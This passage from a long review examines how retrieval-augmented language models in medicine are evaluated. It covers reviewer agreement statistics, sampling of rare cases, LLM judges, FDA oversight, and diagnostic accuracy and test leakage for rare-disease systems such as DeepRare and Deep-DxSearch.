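Few studies use the more revealing designs. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a scoping review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers 157 health care studies up to May 2026. Only 47 (29.9%) evaluated retrieval separately from the final answer, so readers of the other 110 can't tell how many wrong answers began with a bad search. Seventeen studies checked evidence claim by claim, and nine tested how the system handled conflicting evidence.

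Of the 157 studies, 94 (59.9%) used human evaluation, but only 26 of those (27.7%) reported how well the raters agreed. Seventeen studies (10.8%) went beyond offline tests. All 17 included a workflow pilot or user study, two included a prospective clinical study, and three covered real use or monitoring after release. The reviewers counted only what each publication reported, so some teams may have done checks they didn't mention. The reviewers also did not grade the quality of the evaluations.

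### Omissions and unfamiliar diseases

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but omits a dangerous interaction. Reviewers can look up a false statement in an answer, but to notice an omission they have to think of the missing information themselves.

An answer about a rare disease can look complete to a competent doctor because reviewers notice an omission only if they think of the missing fact. As an illustration with invented probabilities, if an answer omits three required facts and a reviewer has a 70% chance of thinking of each, independently of the others, the reviewer notices at least one omission 97% of the time but all three only 34% of the time. For an unfamiliar disease, where the chance might be 10%, the reviewer notices nothing missing 73% of the time.

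With a list of must-have statements, the reviewer can check an answer line by line. Someone who knows the disease should write the list before seeing any answers, since a fluent answer can shape a reader's idea of what belongs on it. A generalist writing the list for an ultra-rare condition would probably leave out the same facts they would fail to notice were missing from an answer.

A reviewer who doesn't know the disease can also miss wrong statements like those that Ahmed and colleagues planted. Such a reviewer can judge only whether an answer is fluent, internally consistent, and cited, and a wrong answer can be all three. Researchers could measure the effect by planting errors in answers about rare diseases and comparing how many of them specialists and generalists catch.

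Until then, review forms should at least record whether the reviewer has treated the disease and offer "I can't judge this" as an option. If a form requires a score, some reviewers will pass answers they don't know enough to judge.

Some test sets are easier because they leave out rare cases. Muhetaer and colleagues started with 138 types of tumour and cancer, merged those with fewer than 500 consultations into broader groups, and drew 10 test cases from each of the 35 resulting groups. Rare lung cancers, for example, became "lung cancer". The merging made sense for building the library, but the experts' ratings provide almost no information about performance on the rare types.

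### When reviewers disagree

Two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree often, even if they never agree on which answers are bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If two doctors judge whether each of 100 answers is factual, a kappa of 1 means they agree on every answer, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce.

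| | Doctor B: factual | Doctor B: not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: factual** | 80 | 10 |
| **Doctor A: not factual** | 5 | 5 |

The two doctors agree on 85 of 100 answers, so pₒ = 0.85. Doctor A passes 90% of answers and doctor B passes 85%, so by chance they would agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.32. Despite the 85% agreement, both doctors failed only five of the 20 answers that at least one of them failed.

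Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, Dₒ is 0.15 and Dₑ is about 0.22, so alpha is again 0.32. Alpha is practical for clinical reviews because it works with any number of reviewers, even when each rates only some of the answers, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

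Low agreement on factuality means that a reported error rate depends heavily on who did the reviewing. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and each reviewer misjudges 15% of answers, whether right or wrong. A reviewer will flag 8.5 of the wrong answers and 13.5 of the 90 correct ones, so the apparent error rate will be 22% and most of the flags will be false alarms. If a second system has a true error rate of 20%, its apparent rate will be 29%, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. If two such reviewers made their mistakes independently, their kappa would be about 0.26.

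In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted part of the user's last message from health questions and had two clinicians independently judge whether the same 50 answers responded appropriately to the missing information. One clinician approved 52% of the answers and the other 70%, with a kappa of 0.47. That 18-point difference is larger than most of the differences between systems in the earlier sections.

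Reviewers may disagree because the rating instructions are vague, because one reviewer knows more, or because doctors genuinely dispute the point, and a low kappa does not distinguish these causes. Only genuine disputes should stay in the results, preferably reported as disputes. Kappa can also be low because nearly all the answers are good, which leaves few bad ones to agree about, so Afrasyab reported a second statistic that is less sensitive to this.

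Researchers can also raise the measured agreement between reviewers by dropping one of them. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the medical experts had a kappa of 0.92 on control questions after the researchers removed one outlier. This is reasonable if the outlier was careless, but it would hide a problem if the outlier was the only specialist.

### Why random samples miss uncommon cases

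A reviewer could check every answer perfectly and still report that the system had no trouble with uncommon cases, because a random sample may contain none of its failures on them. Suppose 1 case in 100 is uncommon and the system fails on half of those. Each randomly chosen case then has a 0.5% chance of being such a failure, so a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of containing none. About 13% of samples would contain no uncommon cases at all.

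A random sample would need about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure on an uncommon case, while a sample of only uncommon cases would need five. Reviewers can therefore over-sample uncommon cases, then weight the results by how common each type of case is to estimate the overall failure rate. For example, they might check 150 common and 50 uncommon cases and find 6 failures among the common cases and 25 among the uncommon ones.

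| Group | Share of real cases | Cases reviewed | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99% | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Uncommon | 1% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Simple total | – | 200 | 31 | 15.5% |
| Weighted total | 100% | – | – | 4.5% |

The unweighted total overstates the everyday failure rate. The weighted total is correct, but it hides the 50% failure rate in one group, so a report should give each group's rate.

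Over-sampling uncommon cases requires a way to find them. Diagnosis codes in hospital records are the obvious choice, but they miss patients whose rare disease no doctor recognised, because those patients' records carry the wrong code. The system may do worst on these patients.

Small samples also leave wide uncertainty. In the dermatology review by Kim and colleagues, each approach omitted a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of 40 cases. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion p from n cases, gives

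[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.15 and n = 40, this is 0.181 ± 0.110, or about 7% to 29%. The "exact" method, which is more cautious, gives the slightly wider range of 6% to 30% mentioned earlier. Either way, the data are compatible with a system that misses one urgent diagnosis in 14 and with one that misses more than one in four. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points on either side would take roughly 200 cases.

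### Language models as cheaper judges

Given these numbers, it is appealing to use a language model as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that did so. Raw agreement between the model and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across the 13 studies for which the review compared it, with a median of 83%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies. One study had raw agreement of 80% but a kappa of only 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 51%.

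Agreement also depends on the choice of expert. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Reporting only the first figure would make the judge look much better than it was.

Language-model judges do best on narrow, well-defined questions. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three language models judged whether a model had given in to the patient in 95 simulated emergency conversations. The panel agreed with each physician (kappa 0.96 and 0.94) about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other (0.94). However, the panel judged that the model had refused appropriately in 55.8% of conversations, compared with 49.5% and 44.2% for the physicians.

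Omissions are much harder for model judges to detect. DeLucia and colleagues tested how well three models judged whether answers to patients' questions were complete. They measured AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above an incomplete one, where 0.5 is guessing. On 540 answers that clinicians had checked for harmful omissions, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. On a larger set it reached 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of the answers, so the judge would have saved them almost no work.

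The judges also found different gaps than the clinicians did. When a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission only 24.6% of the time. For one answer about lifting weights in pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing warning signs and conditions that rule out exercise. GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons, so the 24.6% is a model's estimate. The three judges were GPT-5 Mini and two older open models, and stronger models may do better.

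Giving the judge a checklist helps only if the checklist is good. On the 540 answers, the judges used model-generated checklists, and AUC stayed between 0.50 and 0.51. With clinicians' checklists on the larger set, AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93, but the researchers discount this result because GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to decide which answers were complete. Still, a promising approach is for clinicians to write the must-have statements once and for a model to check thousands of answers against them.

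*MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system that writes case reports on rare diseases, reports a more favourable result. On a ten-point scale, the judge and the clinician scored omissions within two points of each other in 26 of 30 assessments, and factuality in 23 of 30. But a two-point margin is generous, since a 6 and an 8 can mean quite different things to a doctor, and 30 assessments is a small sample.

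A judge may also favour its own family of models. Afrasyab used four judges from different companies and found that each tended to rate its own company's answers more favourably, even after adjusting for each judge's overall leniency. For GPT-5.5 the effect was about 10 percentage points, enough to change which model seemed safest. The judges approved 66% to 84% of answers, all more than the stricter clinician (52%), but the other clinician's rate (70%) was within their range. The test was also imperfect, because 14 of the 33 shortened questions could still be answered.

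A judge that shares training data with the model it scores may also share its gaps in knowledge. Li and colleagues warn that a judge can give high marks to an error that its whole model family fails to recognise. For rare diseases, where the models know least, this could inflate automated scores most where the answers are worst. Judges can also reward appearance. The small models that judged HEG-TKG's answers scored all three versions as similarly verifiable until they received a citation report, whereas the neurologists preferred the answers with real citations.

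A developer can correct for a judge's known errors if experts have checked a sample of its verdicts. Suppose a judge flags 8% of answers as wrong, and in the expert-checked sample it catches half of the wrong answers and falsely flags 2% of the right ones. The true error rate is then (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or 12.5%. If the judge caught only 20% of the wrong answers about rare diseases, the same 8% would mean a true error rate of (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.20 − 0.02), or 33%, and a correction based on common diseases would underestimate it.

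Experts also have to check the judges separately on each criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge matched the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the judges helped little. A judge that is reliable on factual errors may be poor at assessing safety or whether a treatment suits the patient.

### Review after release

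A system that passes its tests can deteriorate when someone updates the library, the model or the prompt. The scoping review suggests that hospitals should track versions, log incidents, periodically repeat the checks on retrieval and evidence, and decide beforehand what result would make them withdraw the system.

Incident reports depend on someone noticing a problem, so they will rarely reveal omissions. Random checks would also catch few failures on uncommon cases. With the same invented rates, a hospital that reviewed 50 random answers a week would see such a failure about once a month, too seldom to notice if the rate doubled. It would help to rerun a fixed set of difficult questions after every change to the system and check that each answer contains the required statements. It would also help to review cases in which the diagnosis later changed, since these are likely to include some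 where the system gave misleading answers.

US regulators are considering how much expert review to expect. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the discussion paper's ideas for testing before release include having clinicians judge the outputs and "shadow deployment", which generally means running software on real cases without letting it affect care. After release, developers might repeat benchmark tests and have clinicians review samples of outputs. The FDA asked for advice on sample sizes. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, a trade that Lenz says it has been reluctant to make in practice.

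In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reported in November that the paper drew hundreds of comments. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools.

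### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to check

The discussion paper's proposals would apply only to medical devices. Decision support software that meets the four legal conditions described at the start is not a device, so the clinician's own review becomes its main safeguard. The FDA's current guidance on those conditions, which is not legally binding, dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. Innolitics, a consultancy, transcribes the full text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

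The FDA advises developers to help clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. Besides naming its sources, the software should display the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Developers should also summarise their validation results so that clinicians can see which groups of patients they did not test. If a developer followed this advice, a doctor treating a rare disease would learn whether the test set included such patients. The FDA also wants the most important information first, to avoid overload. HEG-TKG's answers, which have an average of 181 graph edges behind them, would need careful presentation to meet that standard.

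The latest text adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is as well as whether the decision is time-critical. According to the National Law Review, "time-critical" could describe many health care settings. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a tool that gives patients the same advice remains a device.

The FDA says that recommendations should rest on inputs that do not omit material information. A clinician cannot check this directly, because the screen shows only the passages that the search returned. The FDA notes that developers may need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Such a test could remove a required fact from some answers and count how many clinicians notice.

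## Accuracy on rare diseases

A diagnosis is easier to grade than a longer answer. Many patients with rare diseases eventually get a confirmed diagnosis, often from a genetic test, so researchers can give a system the patient's findings and check whether it names the right disease. They usually report Recall@1, the share of cases in which the system ranks the correct diagnosis first, and Recall@5, the share in which it ranks the correct diagnosis in the top five.

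Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, combined the results of 15 studies found in a search up to February 2026. The models ranked the correct disease first in 43.3% of cases overall, 35.4% when working alone and 52.5% when augmented.

"Augmented" covers three things: retrieval, agents that work through a case in several steps, and fine-tuning, which means further training on specialised material such as patient cases. The 52.5% therefore doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone. One of the eight results behind it, 68.4%, came from a fine-tuned model tested on records from the hospitals that had supplied its training data. Four papers offer a fairer comparison because each tested a model with and without augmentation on the same cases. The gains ranged from 4.5 to 36 percentage points.

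The meta-analysis's total of 39,529 cases counts every patient in those four papers twice, once for each version of the system. Counting them once leaves about 29,400. Two of the largest case sets also overlap.

### Scores depend on the test set

The pooled Recall@1 was 52.0% on RareBench, a public collection of rare disease cases from several sources, and 21.7% on Phenopacket Store, a larger collection of coded case records. Nguyen and colleagues matched the diseases in each collection to Orphanet's prevalence figures. Ultra-rare diseases, by the one-in-a-million cutoff, made up 52.8% of the diseases in Phenopacket Store and 29.3% of those in RareBench.

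Some of the 30-point gap comes from differences in the systems tested. The RareBench figure appears to include two augmented systems, which scored 55.9% and 82.0%, while both Phenopacket Store results come from unaided models. A smaller gap remains among unaided models, whose best scores ranged from 32.3% to 46.0% on RareBench and from 19.9% to 23.6% on Phenopacket Store.

Rarity probably doesn't explain all of that gap either. The researchers could find a frequency for only 49% of the Phenopacket Store diseases. Unaided models scored only 16% to 20% on MAC Medline, a set of published case reports with almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench (30.1%). MAC Medline has 302 cases of 301 diseases, while RAMEDIS, one part of RareBench, has 624 cases of just 74 diseases, so a system can score highly on RAMEDIS by diagnosing a few diseases well.

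### How test cases leak

Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results at high risk of bias. For 18 of them, one reason was possible data leakage, which means that the system may have already encountered the test case or its answer. This can happen in several ways:

- The model read the published case report during its original training.
- The fine-tuning data included the same patient, or other patients with the same small set of diseases.
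- The library contains the case, or the system finds the original report on the web during the test.
- The description of the patient gives the answer away, for example by mentioning a treatment used for only one disease.

Removing exact duplicates from the library does not reliably remove patients who also appear in a test set. One patient may appear as a journal article, a summary that software extracted from it, and a list of coded findings in the test set. A program that looks for identical records will treat these as three patients.

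Modest leakage can inflate a score considerably. If 20% of the test cases have leaked, and the system gets 90% of those right and 40% of the others, it will score 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%, although its accuracy on new patients is 40%.

The only result that Nguyen and colleagues did not rate at high risk of leakage came from MAC, a system in which several copies of a model discuss a case. MAC was tested on cases from reports published after 2022 and scored 34.1%, far below the 52.5% average for augmented systems. Leakage in the other results would produce a gap in this direction, but a single result can't show that leakage caused it.

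A stricter test withholds whole diseases from training. MINT, a small fine-tuned model, ranked the correct disease first in 47.6% of cases when the disease had appeared in its training data and in 7.0% when it had not. A comparison system with retrieval did about twice as well on the unseen diseases, but still ranked the correct one first in only 13.8% of cases. Fine-tuning apparently taught MINT to recognise particular diseases, which helped little with others. The unseen diseases may also have been harder to diagnose, which could explain part of MINT's drop in accuracy.

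### DeepRare

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, the best-known system of this kind. *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

DeepRare first turns the case into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). A language model lists the patient's findings, and software matches each one to the closest standard term and discards any without a close match. Physicians judged 13.1% of the resulting lists incorrect, compared with 58.4% when a language model extracted the terms without this matching step. The lists can still lose detail; one recorded low blood sugar and seizures but not that the low blood sugar was recurrent.

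The system then searches the web, PubMed and other literature, and the rare disease databases Orphanet and OMIM. It also searches a bank of 67,795 solved cases for patients with similar findings, and runs two older diagnostic programs, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder. It uses the results to draft a list of diagnoses, then looks up each disease and checks it against the patient. If it rejects every candidate, it starts again with a deeper search. It returns five ranked diagnoses with references.

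The table shows Recall@1 on seven public test sets for the language model DeepSeek-V3 alone, the same model with ordinary RAG, and DeepRare built on that model.

| Test set | Cases | Model alone | Ordinary RAG | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 40 | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| HMS | 88 | 42.1% | 36.4% | 57.0% |
| LIRICAL | 370 | 33.2% | 29.5% | 56.0% |
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 40.1% | 28.6% | 72.6% |
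| MyGene2 | 146 | 20.8% | 30.1% | 72.6% |
| DDD | 2,283 | 34.0% | 39.4% | 43.0% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | 1,875 | 14.6% | 12.8% | 29.2% |
| Average of the seven sets | – | 27.1% | 31.3% | 57.2% |
| Average over all cases | 5,426 | 27.5% | 28.0% | 43.7% |

Zhao and colleagues' main accuracy figure for DeepRare, 57.2%, gives the 40 cases in MME as much weight as the 2,283 in DDD. If every case counts equally, DeepRare's accuracy is 43.7%, still well above that of the unaided model. Ordinary RAG made almost no difference overall and lowered accuracy on four of the seven sets. The 34.0% for the unaided model on DDD is slightly doubtful, because the paper reports three identical scores on that set for a different model.

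DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in fewer than a third of the MIMIC-IV-Rare cases. These cases come from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries and are closer to everyday practice than cases written up for publication.

DeepRare also outperformed five doctors with at least ten years' experience in rare diseases. It ranked the correct disease first in 64.4% of 163 hospital cases, compared with 54.6% for the doctors. The doctors could use search engines but received only the list of HPO terms. They could not question or examine the patient, which probably hurt their accuracy more than DeepRare's.

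#### With and without the solved cases

The researchers switched off parts of the system to find out where the gains came from. The first four rows below use GPT-4o. The last row uses DeepSeek-V3 on patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai whose diseases do not appear in the case bank.

| Test set | Cases | Model alone | Plus case bank only | Plus all other tools, no case bank | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
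| MME | 40 | 2.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 35.5% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 73.2% |
| LIRICAL | 370 | 31.1% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 51.6% |
| HMS | 88 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Xinhua, diseases not in the bank | 153 | 26.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

On RAMEDIS, almost all of the improvement depends on the case bank. Without it, a system with more than 40 tools did about as well as GPT-4o alone. Zhao and colleagues say that the bank contains cases very similar to those in MME and RAMEDIS, and that they removed only identical ones. Diagnosing by finding a similar past patient is legitimate, and a hospital with good records could benefit in the same way. But the size of the benefit depends on how closely new patients resemble earlier ones, and the resemblance was unusually close in these two sets.

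Switching off the case bank may not remove all the leakage, because PubCaseFinder, which compares patients with published case reports, stayed on. The MME cases come from published papers, and PubCaseFinder scored 40% on them without any language model. Leakage through PubCaseFinder could explain much of the rise from 2.5% to 42.5%.

The Xinhua results are better evidence. On all 975 test cases, DeepRare raised accuracy from 42.4% to 58.3%, a gain of 15.8 points, with 4,845 earlier cases from the same hospital in its case bank. Among the 153 patients whose diseases were missing from the bank, it correctly diagnosed 57, compared with 40 for the model alone, a gain of 11.1 points. About two thirds of the benefit therefore remained when the system had no earlier patient with the same disease to find.

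#### References that support the wrong disease

Ten specialists checked the references for 180 of DeepRare's cases, with three reviewing each case. They judged 95.4% of the references accurate, meaning reliable and directly relevant to the system's diagnosis. The rest either had web addresses that did not exist or were irrelevant because the diagnosis was wrong. The system tests whether each link opens before it shows the answer, but a link that opens can still lead to the wrong page.

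The abstract overstates what the 95.4% means by presenting it as agreement with the system's reasoning. DeepRare ranked the wrong disease first in more than 40% of cases on average, so the score could hardly have been so high if the specialists had rejected every reference that supported a wrong diagnosis. A reference can be real, reliable and relevant to the disease that DeepRare named even if the patient has a different disease.

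### Deep-DxSearch

DeepRare follows a procedure that its developers laid down in advance. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, a team that overlaps with DeepRare's, instead trained a model to decide for itself when and how to search. Their system, Deep-DxSearch, has five actions:

- **Reason:** weigh the evidence so far and decide what to do next.
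- **Look up:** retrieve the typical findings of up to ten named diseases from a set of 16,371 disease profiles, which the researchers call guidelines.
- **Match:** find similar patients among 155,442 records, up to three times.
- **Search:** query PubMed, Wikipedia or textbooks, up to twice.
- **Diagnose:** give up to five diagnoses and stop.

The training method was reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training case several times, software scores every attempt, and the training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely in future. The score has three main parts:

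- m, for matching, is 0.5 if a retrieved patient has the correct disease, minus 0.1 for each match action.
- s, for searching, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the disease names in the search overlap more with the correct one.
- d, for the diagnosis, is 0.2 + 0.6 × (similarity between the model's diagnosis and the correct one) + m.

In the last stage of training, the total score was 0.3m + 0.3s + 0.4d. An attempt in the wrong format scored zero, and the software penalized sequences of actions that the model used too often.

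A model scores 0.83 if it matches twice, finds a patient with the right disease (m = 0.3), runs a perfect search (s = 1) and gives the correct diagnosis (d = 1.1). If it gathers the same evidence but gives a completely wrong diagnosis, d falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.59. If it gives the correct diagnosis from memory without searching, it scores only 0.32. The formula therefore strongly encourages the model to find evidence for the right disease, but gives no credit for ruling out a competing one.

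#### Results at an unseen hospital

On rare disease cases from the same sources as its training data, Deep-DxSearch ranked the correct disease first 52.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 29.4% for GPT-4o. On 798 rare disease cases from Xinhua Hospital that were kept out of training, it scored 46.3%, compared with 35.8% for MedRAG, a standard medical RAG system. MAC scored 45.1%, ranking the correct disease first in about ten fewer cases than Deep-DxSearch.

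A second experiment on the Xinhua cases separates the effect of retrieval from that of training. The medical model Baichuan-M2 scored 27.6% alone, 35.8% with the search tools but no training in how to use them, and 39.3% after the full training. Access to the library added about 8 points, and learning to search it added another 3.5. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 17.5% to 9.6% on these cases, much like MINT's failure on unseen diseases.

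The hospital may not have been entirely new to the system, because the library may have included records of earlier Xinhua patients. The paper lists five sources for the library's patient records, which add up to 147,710 of the 155,442 records. It does not account for the other 7,732, and elsewhere it includes Xinhua among the sources of records for training and retrieval.

#### Removing parts of the library

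Zheng and colleagues removed the sources one at a time, first the literature, then the disease profiles, then the patient records. Their two sets of results for rare diseases do not agree.

| Source removed | Fall in Recall@1, main text | Fall in Recall@1, supplementary table |
|---|---|---|
| Literature and other documents | 1.1 points | 8.3 points |
| Disease profiles | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
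| Patient records | 4.1 points | 17.5 points |

The supplementary figure for the literature also includes the loss of the tool that summarises documents, which explains part of the difference. The larger gap for patient records has no obvious explanation. Patient records mattered most in both versions, as similar cases did for DeepRare on RAMEDIS. Because the researchers removed the sources one after another, each figure also depends on what they had already removed.

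They then kept the patient records but hid those most similar to the test patient. The results for RareBench were as follows.

| Records hidden | Share of records hidden | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71.4% |
| Similarity above 0.95 | 0.8% | 67.6% |
| Similarity above 0.90 | 1.2% | 64.3% |
| Similarity above 0.80 | 9.1% | 60.2% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy is robust and that hiding records with a similarity above 0.90 makes a negligible difference. This seems wrong for RareBench, where hiding 1.2% of the records lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, which suggests that much of the accuracy depended on a few near-copies. The test set has only about 70 cases, so 7 points is roughly five patients, but accuracy also declined steadily under a second measure of similarity. On two larger rare disease sets, accuracy fell by about 5 points when the researchers hid records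 above 0.80.

Deep-DxSearch also helped three physicians diagnose 150 cases, about two thirds of them rare. Their average accuracy rose from 45.6% unaided to 69.1% with the system. With DeepSeek-R1, which had no library to search, their accuracy rose to 60.9%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not require retrieval. The doctors rated Deep-DxSearch much better for transparency but much worse for speed, partly because they had to read the evidence.

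### When the search is not the main problem

Three doctors from outside the project then examined 216 cases in which Deep-DxSearch's first five diagnoses did not include the correct disease. Half the cases involved common diseases and half rare ones. The doctors assigned causes to each failure from 12 categories. The table gives the average number of cases per doctor for the four causes the researchers discuss.

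| Cause of failure | Common diseases (108 cases) | Rare diseases (108 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) | 24 | 31 |
| Failure to separate competing diagnoses | 12 | 18.7 |
| Failure to identify the key findings to search for | 20 | 15 |
| Recorded diagnosis itself debatable | 40 | 15.3 |

For rare diseases, the doctors blamed errors on premature closure about twice as often as on the most common search problem. This is evidence against the idea that better retrieval would fix most of these errors. In the earlier formula, premature closure would mean a low u, the model's use of evidence, which a better retriever can't raise.

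The two causes are hard to separate in practice, though. If a search returns ten patients with a common look-alike and none with the true disease, settling on the look-alike is both a retrieval error and a reasoning error. A doctor reviewing the record would probably conclude that the model stopped too soon. But even after training, the search returned a patient with the correct disease among the 20 most similar records only 60.4% of the time. The scoring formula may also have contributed, since it never rewarded the model for testing an alternative.

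DeepRare's failures look similar. Three specialists used five categories to classify 200 cases in which it had missed the correct disease. In 82, the system had given too much weight to the wrong findings. For example, it sometimes relied on a positive antinuclear antibody test, which occurs in many conditions, and neglected a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which points to only a few. In another 77, it chose a disease that closely resembles the right one, such as Cornelia de Lange syndrome instead of CTCF-related disorder. Only five failures involved misuse of retrieved evidence, but the specialists had no category for evidence that the search never found.

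### Graph retrieval in RareSeek-R1

The strongest result for retrieval on ultra-rare diseases comes from a model connected to a knowledge graph. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built RareSeek-R1 by training a 70-billion-parameter model on 149,341 texts about rare diseases, about a third of them hospital records, and then on 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning. They connected the trained model to a graph that links genetic variants, genes, findings and diseases, using sources such as Orphanet, OMIM and ClinVar.

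Nguyen and colleagues report that most unaided and fine-tuned models scored between 19.2% and 23.6% on Phenopacket Store, the test set with the most ultra-rare diseases. RareSeek-R1 with its graph scored 41.4%, so the graph roughly doubled accuracy. A curated graph suits these cases because their findings are already in HPO terms, which the graph also uses to describe diseases. There is therefore little need for the matching step that causes so much trouble with ordinary notes.

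The overlap that simplifies the search may also make the test too easy, because the databases behind the graph draw on published reports and probably on some of the same patients as the test. Phenopacket Store files also name the genetic variant that causes the disease, and RareSeek-R1 scored 47.9% when given variants alone. Yang and colleagues report that retrieval helped most when the model had both the clinical notes and a shortlist of variants, so the gain is likely to be smaller for a patient without genetic results.

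Fine-tuning alone had less consistent effects. Without the graph, RareSeek-R1 scored 68.4% on records from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 71.9% on 283 cases from other hospitals, but only 39.2% on RareBench, where GPT-5 scored 35.3%. The hospital cases were full notes, while the RareBench cases were short lists of findings. Reducing the notes from the first group of hospitals to lists of findings lowered the score from 68.4% to 19.2%.

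They attribute this drop to useful information missing from the lists, such as family history, scans, genetic findings, the course of the disease and the response to treatment. But a note that reports the patient's genetic result or a treatment specific to the disease already contains part of the diagnosis. Cleaning doesn't always remove such clues. Doctors checked 25 rare disease records that Zheng and colleagues had prepared from the Boston hospital's notes, and found that three still revealed the diagnosis.

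### Comparison with Exomiser

Before language models, the main software for diagnosing rare diseases matched a patient's findings to curated disease profiles. Language models are usually compared with Exomiser, which takes HPO terms and, when available, the patient's exome, the part of the genome that codes for proteins. It filters out variants that are common in the population, estimates how damaging the rest are, checks whether they fit the pattern of inheritance, and combines this with how well the findings match the diseases linked to each gene. Exomiser cannot invent a disease, but it does not write an explanation for its results.

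Results for Exomiser range from 5% to 58%, depending mainly on what it receives.

| Test cases | What Exomiser received | Exomiser, Recall@1 | Language-model system, Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 from Xinhua Hospital | Findings and exome | 55.9% | 69.1% (DeepRare) |
| 162 from a children's hospital in Hunan | Findings and exome | 58.0% | 63.6% (DeepRare) |
| 1,197 from RareBench | Curated findings | 23.2% | 39.2% (RareSeek-R1) |
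| 4,306 hospital records | Findings extracted by software | 5.7% | 68.4% (RareSeek-R1, full notes) |
| 283 records from other hospitals | Findings extracted by software | 4.6% | 71.9% (RareSeek-R1, full notes) |

The last two rows are not a fair test of Exomiser because software extracted the findings from the notes, and many were irrelevant to the disease. Yang and colleagues repeated the larger test using only the extracted findings that belong to the profile of the patient's confirmed disease. Among patients with more than four such findings, Exomiser's Recall@5 rose from 13.4% to 42.7%. Selecting findings this way requires knowing the diagnosis, so it can't be done for a new patient, but the experiment shows how much irrelevant findings reduce a matching program's accuracy. On RareBench, where people had curated the findings, Exomiser ranked the correct disease in its top ten almost exactly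 as often as RareSeek-R1 (57.5% and 57.7%).

DeepRare uses Exomiser to analyse genetic data, so the difference between the first two rows shows what the rest of the system adds. DeepRare correctly diagnosed about 22 more patients than Exomiser at Xinhua and nine more in Hunan, though the Hunan difference could be chance. The genetic data mattered more. Without it, DeepRare scored 39.9% at Xinhua and 33.3% in Hunan on the same patients, lower than Exomiser scored with it.

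*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with older diagnostic tools and found the older tools more accurate. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the correct disease first in 23.6% of 5,213 Phenopacket Store cases. None of the models could search a library, and newer ones would probably do better. A hospital that has exome data and carefully coded findings still has good reason to run Exomiser first and give its results to the language model, as DeepRare does. If the hospital has only free-text notes, the language model has the clearer advantage because it can read them directly.

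## Accuracy on atypical patients, long records and real clinical questions

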